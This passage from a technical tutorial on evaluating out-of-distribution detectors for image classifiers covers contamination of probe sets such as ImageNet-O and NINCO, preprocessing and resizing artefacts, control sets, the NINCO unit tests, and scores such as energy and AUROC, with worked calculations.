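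Some sets consist of images that have already fooled a model. Hendrycks and colleagues made the best-known one, ImageNet-O, from images in the larger ImageNet collection that did not belong to the thousand classes. They kept the images that a ResNet-50 classified with confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Such a set can show whether different networks share the same weaknesses but, like the evolved fooling images, not how common those weaknesses are. If a network is confidently wrong on 2% of a million foreign images, a search will find 20,000 examples, and a set made from them will make the network appear to be always wrong.

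The useful result is therefore how other networks did on ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score 16.7%, the share of foreign images in the test. A DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, scored 16.1%, and the larger of two vision transformers scored 24.8%. So the images that fooled one network also fooled networks with quite different designs.

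### Familiar objects in unfamiliar sets

A probe set only works if its images show none of the trained classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for the sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. They drew 400 random images from each set and inspected each one for any object from the thousand classes, even in the background. They excluded unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. A trained class appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (plants, animals and fungi) and 25.6% from Textures. Among the larger everyday and far sets, only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and iNaturalist Plants (2.5%) were fairly clean.

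They distinguish two ways this *contamination* arises. In categorical contamination, a whole category of the probe set overlaps with a trained class. For example, Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Comparing the two lists of names can reveal such overlaps, but not always. ImageNet-21K has a category "police dog" that the category tree does not place under any breed, but most of its photographs show German shepherds.

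Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a foreign category also shows a trained class. "Table knife" is not an ImageNet class, but many photographs of table knives also show a plate, which is a trained class. Images in the Textures category "striped" often show a zebra. After other researchers removed four overlapping categories from Textures, such as "honeycombed", the share of familiar images fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%. The share in ImageNet-O was 20.2%, even though the graduate students who assembled it had memorised class lists to avoid familiar images.

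Probe images for digit classifiers can also contain digits. A photograph of a street may include a house number, and a clock face shows several digits. Handwritten letters are a bigger problem because an O can look exactly like a 0, and an I or an L like a 1, and these are three of the 26 letters. The 82.1% mean confidence on letters may be partly due to answers that a person would find sensible.

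Contamination makes every detector look worse, especially the good ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, a trained class, with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which the evaluation counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly classified the image as "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

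The effect is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of the probe set that shows a trained class, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of the truly foreign images that it accepts. The measured error rate is then

m = c·a + (1 − c)·f

At the FPR@95 threshold, a perfect detector would accept 95% of the familiar images in Places and none of the foreign ones, so its measured error rate would be 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%.

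On the same set, the measured error rate can make a worse detector look better. Suppose one detector accepts 95% of the familiar images and 30% of the foreign ones, which gives a measured error rate of 69%. A second detector accepts only 50% of the familiar images and 40% of the foreign ones. It is worse in both respects, but its measured error rate is only 46%.

Real evaluations have the same kind of distortion. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from their sample of Species, a detector based on softmax confidence gained 25.6% and a Mahalanobis detector gained 33.2%, both on the same vision transformer. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were images that contained a trained class.

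Class names alone don't settle which images to remove when cleaning a set. ImageNet's class "orangutan" includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that a Sumatran orangutan is not foreign, because they count an image as foreign only if it fits none of the names given for a class. They kept the northern elephant seal as foreign because it has no external ears and so is not a sea lion. For NINCO they checked every image, with a network's five most likely ImageNet classes shown beside it as a reminder, and dropped anything ambiguous. They conclude that building a set that is both clean and difficult requires looking at the images, since a program able to do the filtering would already have solved the problem of detecting foreign images.

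### Foreign images inside ImageNet itself

ImageNet itself is also contaminated with photographs that belong to none of its thousand classes. An earlier project relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to measure accuracy on ImageNet and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined each of the 2,597 and found 655, in 522 different categories, that show something outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

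Two annotators independently examined each photograph, using a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original ImageNet label. They also compared the photograph with the classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to it, and with those that earlier annotators had often confused with its label. To call an image foreign, an annotator had to name what it showed and find no trained class anywhere in it. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they left the image out unless all three agreed.

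Only a quarter of the candidates passed. The annotators found a trained class in 962 of them (37%) and could not decide about another 980. The earlier project had marked 474 of the photographs as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those contained one. When a classifier has a thousand classes, one look by an expert is evidently not enough to rule them all out.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight supervised networks, each with 21 detectors. The lowest FPR@95 for any pairing of network and detector was 64.4%. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer called EVA02-L, had a lowest FPR@95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. They also tested EVA02-L on the sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues had inspected. The table gives the best result from the 21 detectors on each set. The third column gives the result of the 95% calculation above for each contamination rate.

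| Probe set | Images showing a trained class | Perfect detector would show | Best result for EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 40.2% |
| SSB easy | 53.4% | 51% | 30.0% |
| SSB hard | 41.6% | 40% | 33.1% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | 36% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% | 48.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 26% | 11.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 21.2% |
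| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist Plants | 2.5% | 2% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD | removed by hand | 0% | 18.8% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 0% | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 0% | 65.0% |

The same network's error rate ranges from 1.2% to 65.0% depending on the probe set.

On nine of the eleven contaminated sets, EVA02-L also scored lower than a perfect detector would. Small differences mean little, because the contamination rates come from samples of 400 and the two papers did not always use the same selection of images from a set. On Places, however, it accepted at most 43% of the images showing a trained class, far below the 95% in the calculation, and even that figure assumes that every image it accepted showed one. This is probably because the familiar objects in these scenes are often small or in the background, while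 most ImageNet photographs show their object clearly. Choosing the detector with the lowest figure for each set also favours detectors that miss these objects. One therefore can't correct a measured rate by subtracting 57 points. The formula requires the real value of a, which one can only get by finding the familiar images and counting how many the detector accepts.

Vision-language models did no better at first. Such a model turns images and words into vectors in a shared space, and it classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of the class names. With detectors that use only the thousand class names, the best FPR@95 for each of the eight models was between 71.8% and 87.0%. But these models can also take additional names for things outside the trained classes. If A is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the class names, and B is the same sum over the additional names, the score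 is

s = A / (A + B)

and a low score marks the image as foreign. Small differences matter a great deal here. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one class name and 0.32 to one additional name, and the rest are negligible, s is only 0.12.

The choice of additional names mattered more than the choice of model. With words from a general dictionary that were unlike any class name, the mean FPR@95 was 74.6%. Using close relatives of every class, suggested by a language model, lowered it to 58.6%, and the best single result was about 51%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 categories, the mean fell to 13.8%. Nobody would have that list in practice, but the result shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the trained classes when given the right alternative names.

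These 655 images are a demanding test. They come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't exploit a difference in how people collected them. Each had also passed the human check under the wrong label when ImageNet was made, which means people had mistaken it for something else. The set's error rates therefore apply to the images most easily confused with the trained classes, which a photo-sorting program will meet less often than ordinary strange pictures.

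The small size of the set matters much less than the choice of images. If a detector accepts a share p of the images in a very large set, the standard error of the rate in a random sample of n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n), or 1.95 percentage points for 655 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew repeated samples of 655 images from each of the other sets, and the results had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The spread between sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points.

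However, a stricter threshold needs more *familiar* images. Krumpl and colleagues argue for accepting 99% of them instead of 95%, because food producers would not want to throw away 5% of good food. With 400 familiar images, only the four lowest scores would fall below that threshold. Moving from 95% to 99% raised the average error rate of softmax confidence on their images from 62% to 81%.

### Images the model has seen before

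Even a clean set can give a misleading result if the network has already learned from similar pictures. Many current networks train first on ImageNet-21K and then on the thousand classes. ImageNet-OOD comes entirely from ImageNet-21K, and Krumpl and colleagues warn that this overlap can make detectors look better than they are. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same warning about ImageNet-O and advised using it only with models trained on the thousand classes alone. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, which may partly explain why it did only slightly worse on a set designed to be hard than on NINCO.

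The evidence that exposure inflates results is inconclusive. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, training first on the larger collection raised a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-O from 16.2% to 21.9%, but more training data could have helped for other reasons. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared how much such training helped with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and with those that don't, and saw no substantial difference. For models trained on vast collections from the internet, a tester usually can't check for exposure. Krumpl and colleagues avoid the problem by using photographs they took themselves, each of a different physical object, but only for a narrow domain.

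Exposure can also affect a detector's reference data, the familiar images from which it learns what normal features look like. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, meaning that it usually ranked foreign documents as more familiar than the familiar ones.

Balachandran chose memos as the supposedly foreign documents because they resemble the other classes. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data still contained them, so the detector was correct not to flag them as unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such a detector can only test whether an input is unusual. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. When he used the original network and tested it with advertisements,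 a class it had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.936.

He suggests a way to spot the mistake without retraining. The tester trains a simple linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposedly foreign class from the others using the network's features. If this classifier succeeds almost perfectly while every ordinary detector stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the class was probably in the training data. The test found 18 of the 20 errors he planted and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair. Standard pairs of separate datasets therefore seem to be free of this mistake, which is a risk mainly for testers who make their own near set by setting aside some of a dataset's classes.

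### A procedure for choosing

The following steps assume a classifier with a known list of classes, such as a digit reader.

1. Write down the question and the kind of image it concerns. "What does the reader do with a blank or damaged form?" calls for synthetic patterns and spoiled scans. "Does it notice letters?" calls for near images. If strange inputs from real use are available, take a random sample of those first.

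2. Decide what counts as a familiar image before looking at any outputs. For a digit reader, this means deciding whether a house number in the background counts, and what to do about the letter O.

3. Choose at least two kinds of set and keep their results apart. Fix the choice before running the classifier, because replacing a set whose results are dull is also a search.

4. Compare the list of categories in each set with the classifier's classes, including synonyms, broader terms and narrower terms, and remove the overlaps.

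5. Draw 400 images at random from what is left and look at each one at full size, including the background. Mark it as familiar, foreign or unclear. At ten seconds an image this takes a little over an hour. If 40 of the 400 are familiar, the contamination rate is 10%, give or take 3 points. If none are, it is probably below 1%.

6. If the sample contains more than a few familiar images, inspect the whole set, or use only the inspected images that are clearly foreign. With 400 clean images, the standard error of a measured rate is at most 2.5 points, which is enough for most purposes.

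7. Find out what the network trained on, including any earlier training on a larger collection, and check that no probe class appears there or in the detector's reference data. Where the records don't exist, add some photographs taken after the network was trained.

8. If the test involves a threshold or any other setting that somebody has to tune, use a different foreign set for the tuning. Krumpl and colleagues set aside six of their non-food classes for this.

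9. Publish the selection rule and the number of images with every rate, together with the contamination found in the sample. Give the results for each class of probe image as well as the average, so that a reader who cares about fur seals can find them.

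## Preparing the images and the controls

A photograph has to be converted before a digit classifier can process it. A picture of a chicken might have 640 by 480 pixels in colour, while the classifier takes 28 by 28 grey values. The tester has to crop the picture, shrink it, remove the colour, decide whether to swap light and dark, and rescale the pixel values. Any of these steps can change the answer, so high confidence on a photograph may come from the preparation rather than the chicken. Dupont gives the size and format of his converted picture but doesn't say how he cropped it or whether he tried it at another brightness, so nobody can tell how much of the 99.9% came from these choices.

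### Fitting a photograph to the model

Cutting a square from the middle of a 640 by 480 photograph loses a quarter of it, which may include a bird's head. Squeezing the whole photograph into a square makes everything in it narrower. Adding black bars above and below keeps the proportions but creates two long horizontal edges, and a network trained to recognize digits may respond to these edges as it does to the strokes of a digit.

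The edges of the frame also matter because their pixels are almost always black in MNIST, where each digit is scaled to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred in a 28 by 28 frame. In a fully connected network that takes black as 0, a weight attached to a pixel that was always black in training gets no update from the data, so it keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. If a photograph has bright pixels at the edges, these weights add random amounts to the network's computations.

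Shrinking a 480-pixel square image to 28 pixels on a side replaces each block of about 17 by 17 pixels with a single value. It is better to average all of the nearly 300 pixels in the block than to take one or blend the nearest four, because ignoring the rest turns fine detail such as feathers or gravel into speckle. Image libraries differ in which of these methods they use by default.

A common formula for converting an image to greyscale calculates brightness as 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue. With this formula, a pure red comb has a brightness of 0.30 and stands out against pure green grass at 0.59. A plain average of the three colours gives 0.33 for both, so the comb can't be distinguished from the grass.

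**Polarity.** MNIST digits are white on black, while most scanned handwriting is dark on light, so a tester who forgets to invert the scans will get poor results even on ordinary digits. A photograph has no correct polarity, so it is best to run both the original and the inverted version and report both results. Keeping only the more striking result amounts to searching for one.

**Normalisation.** For many networks, the tester prepares each image by subtracting the mean pixel value of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the mean and standard deviation for MNIST are 0.1307 and 0.3081, so black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. The probe images need the same two numbers. If the tester skips this step, the network receives what it would normally get from a faded copy of the picture, with black at 0.13 and white at 0.44.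 Leaving the pixels on their original scale of 0 to 255 is a worse mistake, because it makes the input 255 times too large and can push the confidence close to 100% whatever the picture shows.

Normalizing the photographs with their own mean and standard deviation is also wrong for the main test, because it hides a difference in brightness that the classifier would face in use.

### Brightness before content

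The size of this difference is easy to calculate. If the pixels of a set of images have mean m and standard deviation s, the average squared pixel value is m² + s². For images of n pixels, the root-mean-square norm is therefore

√(n(m² + s²))

For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the typical Euclidean norm of the pixel values is √(784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²)), or about 9.4. For a greyscale photograph of the same size, with an illustrative mean of 0.45 and standard deviation of 0.25, the norm is about 14.4. The photograph's norm is therefore about 1.5 times that of a typical digit, regardless of its subject.

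| Image, 28 by 28 | Mean | Deviation | Norm, raw pixels | Norm after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.13 | 0.31 | 9.4 | 28.0 |
| Digits, light and dark swapped | 0.87 | 0.31 | 25.8 | 72.7 |
| Photograph | 0.45 | 0.25 | 14.4 | 36.9 |
| Photograph, light and dark swapped | 0.55 | 0.25 | 16.9 | 44.4 |
| Plain grey | 0.45 | 0 | 12.6 | 29.0 |
| Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.29 | 16.2 | 42.6 |
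| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.9 |

A plain grey square with the photograph's mean has a norm of 12.6, so most of the excess comes from overall brightness. Normalisation narrows the gap between photograph and digits to about a third but doesn't remove it. Swapping light and dark in a digit nearly triples its norm, although a person would still read it easily.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by a positive factor multiplies the logits by the same factor. Such a network might give a photograph 75% for its top digit, with the other nine tied, when the tester has darkened it to the norm of a digit, and 95% at full brightness. Real networks have biases, and extra brightness may also change the top digit, so the tester has to measure the effect by running the same photograph at several brightness levels.

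### Resizing artefacts in two standard sets

Many researchers tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with two probe sets of shrunken photographs, one from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and one from ImageNet (the latter set is often listed as TinyImageNet). Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that incorrect resizing had left artificial noise in both sets.

To show how much this noise gave away, they built a detector with no neural network in it. It first computes an image's *total variation*, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

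TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector then takes the difference between TV(x) and the average for the training images, ignoring the sign, and treats a large difference as a sign that the image is foreign. It measures only how smooth a picture is. Tack and colleagues also made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing function. The table compares the AUROC of this smoothness score with that of three detectors based on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

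| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Softmax confidence, ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

The rotation detector uses a network trained to recognise how far a picture has been rotated. CSI trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture and to tell rotated copies apart.

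On both original sets, the smoothness score did better than the softmax confidence of a trained classifier. On the fixed sets, it was close to guessing or worse. The network detectors also did worse on the fixed sets, but by very different amounts. On LSUN, softmax confidence lost 3.2 points and rotation prediction lost 11.5. CSI's chance of ranking a foreign image as more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 image rose from 2.5% to 9.7%. On ImageNet, the artefacts changed which detector ranked higher, with rotation prediction ahead of softmax confidence on the original set but behind it on the fixed one.

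Resizing may not explain the whole drop, because the fixed sets contain newly sampled photographs. The new ImageNet set, for example, has 10,000 images from 26 classes. Resizing the same photographs again would have given a cleaner comparison. Still, the collapse of the smoothness score suggests that the artefacts mattered a great deal.

The smoothness score also reached 85.9% on SVHN, the set of street numbers, where Tack and colleagues report no resizing fault. Probe images can differ from the training images in smoothness because of what they show. A few lines of code can compute this score for a new probe set. If the score separates the probe images from the training images well, a detector's success on that set is weak evidence that the detector responds to unfamiliar objects.

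### Controls and what each one isolates

A control set is a group of images run through the same code as the probe set to show which property of the probe images caused a result. Changing the network instead of the images can serve the same purpose.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test digits, before and after the photograph pipeline | Digits and network | Preparation |
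| Photographs and the same photographs with shuffled pixels | All pixel values, so brightness, contrast and norm | Arrangement |
| Photographs, before and after matching to the digits | Objects and layout | Brightness and contrast |
| Photographs and noise of the same norm | Network and input size | Everything the picture shows |
| Trained and untrained network | Design and images | What the network learned |
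| Several training seeds | Design, training data and images | Starting weights and the order of training images |

To check the preparation, the tester enlarges the test digits to the size of the photographs, saves them in the same file format and runs them through the same code. If accuracy drops from 98% to 90%, the preparation caused the drop. Processing alone can make familiar images look unfamiliar. Tack and colleagues trained networks without labels on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, then tested whether a detector could distinguish new images of that class from altered ones. The AUROC was 76.0% for blurred images, 74.4% for images with added noise and 85.2% for rotated images.

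This control can miss a poor greyscale formula or resizing method, because digits have no colour and little fine texture. To check those steps, it is better to prepare the same photographs in two ways and compare the classifier's answers.

Moving the pixels of a chicken photograph to random positions destroys the bird's shape but keeps every pixel value. If the network is just as confident on the shuffled version, its confidence did not depend on the shape.

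A drop in confidence is harder to interpret because shuffling also makes the picture much rougher. In a shuffled image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. If neighbouring pixels in the original have a correlation of 0.9, their average squared difference is only a tenth as large. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use shuffled photographs both with and without a blur applied afterwards. But a Gaussian blur with a width of 4 pixels reduces the standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.02, which leaves an almost plain grey square unless the tester restores the contrast.

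Another option is to cut the picture into equal blocks and shuffle them, which preserves the texture within each block. Tack and colleagues tried this among other alterations, and their detector separated the shuffled images from the originals with an AUROC of 83.8%.

**Matched brightness and contrast.** The simplest match is to multiply every pixel of the illustrative photograph by 0.65, which gives it the same norm as a digit. Its mean pixel value is then 0.29, still more than twice the digits' mean.

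Matching the mean and the standard deviation together is harder. Shifting and stretching the values to a mean of 0.13 and a deviation of 0.31 pushes every pixel darker than 0.34 below black. If the brightness values follow a bell curve, that is a third of the picture. Clipping those pixels to black changes the mean to 0.20 and the deviation to 0.22, so neither matches its target.

The tester can match a photograph's brightness, contrast and norm exactly to those of a digit image by sorting the pixels of both from dark to light, then giving each photograph pixel the value of the digit pixel with the same rank. But most of a digit image is black, so the photograph becomes a few bright patches on a black background and may look more like a digit. If confidence rises after this match, the new resemblance could be the reason.

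Noise shows which answer the network tends to give when there is nothing to recognise. If a network calls both the chicken and the noise a 5, the tester can conclude little about the chicken from that label. Uniform noise is brighter than the illustrative photograph, so the tester should scale the noise to the photograph's norm.

An untrained network of the same design, with random starting weights, usually gives every digit a probability of roughly 10% because its logits are small, so comparing its confidence with the trained network's is not informative. It is more useful to fit the same detector to the features of both networks. If the detector separates photographs from digits equally well with random weights, differences such as brightness and texture are enough for the task, and the detector's success is not evidence that the network learned anything about unfamiliar objects during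 training.

Training the network from several seeds shows how much the result varies between runs. Testing 10,000 images on one network gives a precise result for that network only. Dupont's 63.4% has a standard error of about 0.5 points as an estimate of the network's rate on further clothing images, but another training run could produce a different rate. If five runs gave 48%, 55%, 60%, 63% and 71%, their mean would be 59.4% with a standard error of 3.9 points, and adding images would do little to reduce that error. Some measures vary much less between runs. In the five trials by Tack and colleagues, the AUROC of softmax confidence on the original LSUN set had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

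### The NINCO unit tests

For ImageNet classifiers, testers can use the 17 synthetic unit tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues published alongside NINCO. Each test has 400 images, and the tests fall into five groups:

- plain images: black, white, random greys and random colours
- stripes: two sets with three broad stripes, one with 4 to 20 horizontal stripes and one with 4 to 20 vertical stripes
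- unsmoothed noise: uniform, Gaussian, and noise in which each colour value is either 0 or 1
- smoothed patterns: three kinds of smooth noise, and blobs
- ImageNet photographs with shuffled pixels, with and without blurring

The images have the same sizes and file formats as random ImageNet photographs, so a detector can't use either to pick them out. A detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures, which should be zero, instead of an average.

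Some of the detectors that did best on natural photographs failed these tests. ViM, which measures how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features, failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. So did the Mahalanobis detector and a variant called relative Mahalanobis, although the variant was the best or nearly the best detector on NINCO for most networks. The table gives the FPR@95 of four detectors on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The cosine detector compares the direction of an image's features with the average for each class.

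| Network and detector | NINCO photographs | Black | White | Greys | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, softmax confidence | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, softmax confidence | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% |
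| ViT, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, cosine | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, ViM had the lowest error rate of the four on photographs but accepted every black, white and grey image. It accepted only 0.5% of the images in random plain colours, so a tester who used only that set would have missed the failure. A covered lens or a broken camera is much more likely to produce a black image than one in a random colour. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so a detector usually accepts all of them or none, and the 400 results amount to a single observation.

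A detector can do well on photographs and still pass these tests. The Mahalanobis detector on the ViT, the best combination on NINCO, passed all 17. Softmax confidence isn't always safer. On BiT-M, another convolutional network, it failed 11 tests, while ViM and both Mahalanobis detectors failed none. The results therefore depend on the particular pairing of network and detector, not on the detector alone.

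The Mahalanobis failures may occur because plain images activate few of a network's units and so produce small features, which can make such a detector miss them. The unit tests record only which images a detector accepts, so they can't confirm this.

For a digit reader, the tester has to remake the images at 28 by 28 pixels and shrink the blur widths, since the smooth noise uses widths of 10 to 85 pixels, meant for much larger photographs. Some tests also change meaning. A blank form becomes a black frame when light and dark are swapped, and a black frame is closer to a digit than most photographs are. The tester should create the black frame before normalisation, which turns black into −0.42. If a network expects normalised pixels, an array of zeros fed directly to it represents a dark grey square with a brightness of 0.13.

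## Measuring the outputs

Running 10,000 prepared images through a digit classifier takes seconds, and the later analysis depends on what the tester saves. A useful record for each image includes all the logits, the predicted class, the features, the file name, the category of the probe image and the version of the preparation code. The in-distribution test images need the same record, plus whether the classifier got each one right, because most of the measures below compare the two groups. For an ImageNet network with 1,000 logits and 2,048 features, the records for 10,000 images take up only about 120 megabytes.

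Saving only the probabilities loses information, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Rounding loses more information. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability of a digit classifier becomes exactly 1 once the top logit leads the other nine by more than about 19, so images with leads of 20 and 40 get the same top probability. Saving only the top logit isn't enough either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes an image that an MNIST classifier labelled 2. The ten logits together were more unusual than the logit for 2 alone, mainly because of the values for 0 and 8.

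### Scores for a single image

The tester can compute several scores from this record. Here zₖ is the logit of digit k, pₖ is its softmax probability, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the features.

| Score | Formula | Familiar images usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the largest pₖ | high values |
| Entropy | −(p₀ log p₀ + … + p₉ log p₉) | low values |
| Maximum logit | the largest zₖ | high values |
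| Energy | −log[exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉)] | low values |
| Logit gap | the largest zₖ minus the average of the other nine | high values |
| Feature norm | √(h₁² + h₂² + …) | high values |

Unlike the other scores, entropy and energy are usually higher for unrelated photographs, so the tester has to reverse their sign before computing an AUROC. Otherwise, an AUROC of 0.72 becomes 0.28.

Entropy is 0 for a completely certain answer and log 10, or 2.30, for ten equal probabilities. Unlike confidence, it depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability. An answer split evenly between 3 and 5 has a confidence of 50% and an entropy of 0.69. An answer of 50% for the 3, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine digits, has the same confidence but an entropy of 1.79. The first answer suits a badly written digit better than a picture that doesn't look much like anything, for which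 the second is more suitable. The distinction seems to matter little for detection, since Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the distance from ten equal probabilities as a score, which is 2.30 minus the entropy, and its AUROCs closely followed those of confidence.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as a replacement for confidence. The two are related by

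log(confidence) = maximum logit + energy

If one image has a logit of 12 for the digit 5 and 0 for every other digit, and another has 2 for the 5 and −10 for the rest, both have a confidence of 99.99%, but their energies are −12 and −2. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A familiar photograph had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a street number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

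By the formula above, the maximum logits in that pair were about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would have separated the two images equally well. The two scores are nearly equal whenever confidence is close to 1. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by less than 0.6 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for near and far probe sets.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the training data, so that unlikely images get high energy. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding 5 to all ten logits lowers the energy by 5 without changing the training loss. Researchers therefore have to test whether energy separates familiar from foreign images in each network, and they can't directly compare the energies of two networks.

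Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed a newer measure, the logit gap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is the difference between the top logit and the average of the others. In a vision-language model, they saw that familiar and foreign images often had similar average logits, but familiar images had a higher top logit and lower ones elsewhere. When there are many classes, they average only the highest-ranked logits, because those of very unlikely classes are mostly noise for this purpose.

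Feature norms also need a reference from the same network. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the last layer does not change the outputs, so a norm of 20 cannot be interpreted by itself. Dividing each norm by the median norm for the test digits is more informative.

### The histogram of answers

The scores above describe single images. To see which answers the classifier prefers across a whole probe set, let rₖ be the share of probe images that it labels k and qₖ the share of k in the training set. A simple measure of the difference is

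D = ½ (|r₀ − q₀| + |r₁ − q₁| + … + |r₉ − q₉|)

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two histograms to match. For the errors on random noise that Goodfellow and colleagues counted, 45.3% of them 5s against 9.0% of the training digits, D is at least 0.36.

This histogram is a poor test of whether the outputs drift towards the class frequencies. If the drift is complete, the network outputs the class frequencies for every picture. The largest is 11.2%, for the digit 1, so the network labels every picture 1 and D is 0.89. The image-by-image distance that Kang and colleagues used is the right measure of drift.

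### AUROC and false acceptances by hand

A classifier might have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on five digits, and 0.98, 0.92, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 on five probe images. Its AUROC is the fraction of all digit-probe pairs in which the digit has the higher confidence.

| Digit's confidence | Probe images with a lower confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 3 |
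| 0.60 | 2 |
| Total | 18 of 25 |

The AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72. A tied pair would count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all ten would not change the AUROC.

A detector in use needs a confidence threshold for accepting images. At 0.90, it keeps four of the five digits (80%) but also accepts two of the five probe images, those at 0.98 and 0.92, so its false-acceptance rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 keeps all five digits but accepts three probe images. FPR@95 is the false-acceptance rate at the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images (here, the digits). That threshold can't be determined from only five digits.

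The result also depends on whether the familiar group includes the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose the digit at 0.60 was a 7 that the classifier read as a 1. Without it, the AUROC rises to 16/20, or 0.80. In general,

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct images + error rate × AUROC for misclassified images

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40, which gives 0.72 again.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured both parts for 56 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the averages for confidence and for two detectors that use features, KNN and GRAM. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.

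| Score | Correct images against probes | Misclassified images against probes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Confidence is the best of the three on correctly classified images. It is by far the worst on misclassified ones, because a classifier tends to be unsure when it is wrong as well as when the image is foreign. Leaving out the misclassified images therefore makes confidence look better. Whether that is fair depends on how the classifier will be used. If a mail sorter sends doubtful digits to a person, it may not matter whether a rejected image was a smudged 7 or an unrelated photograph.

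### The protocol of Hendrycks and Gimpel

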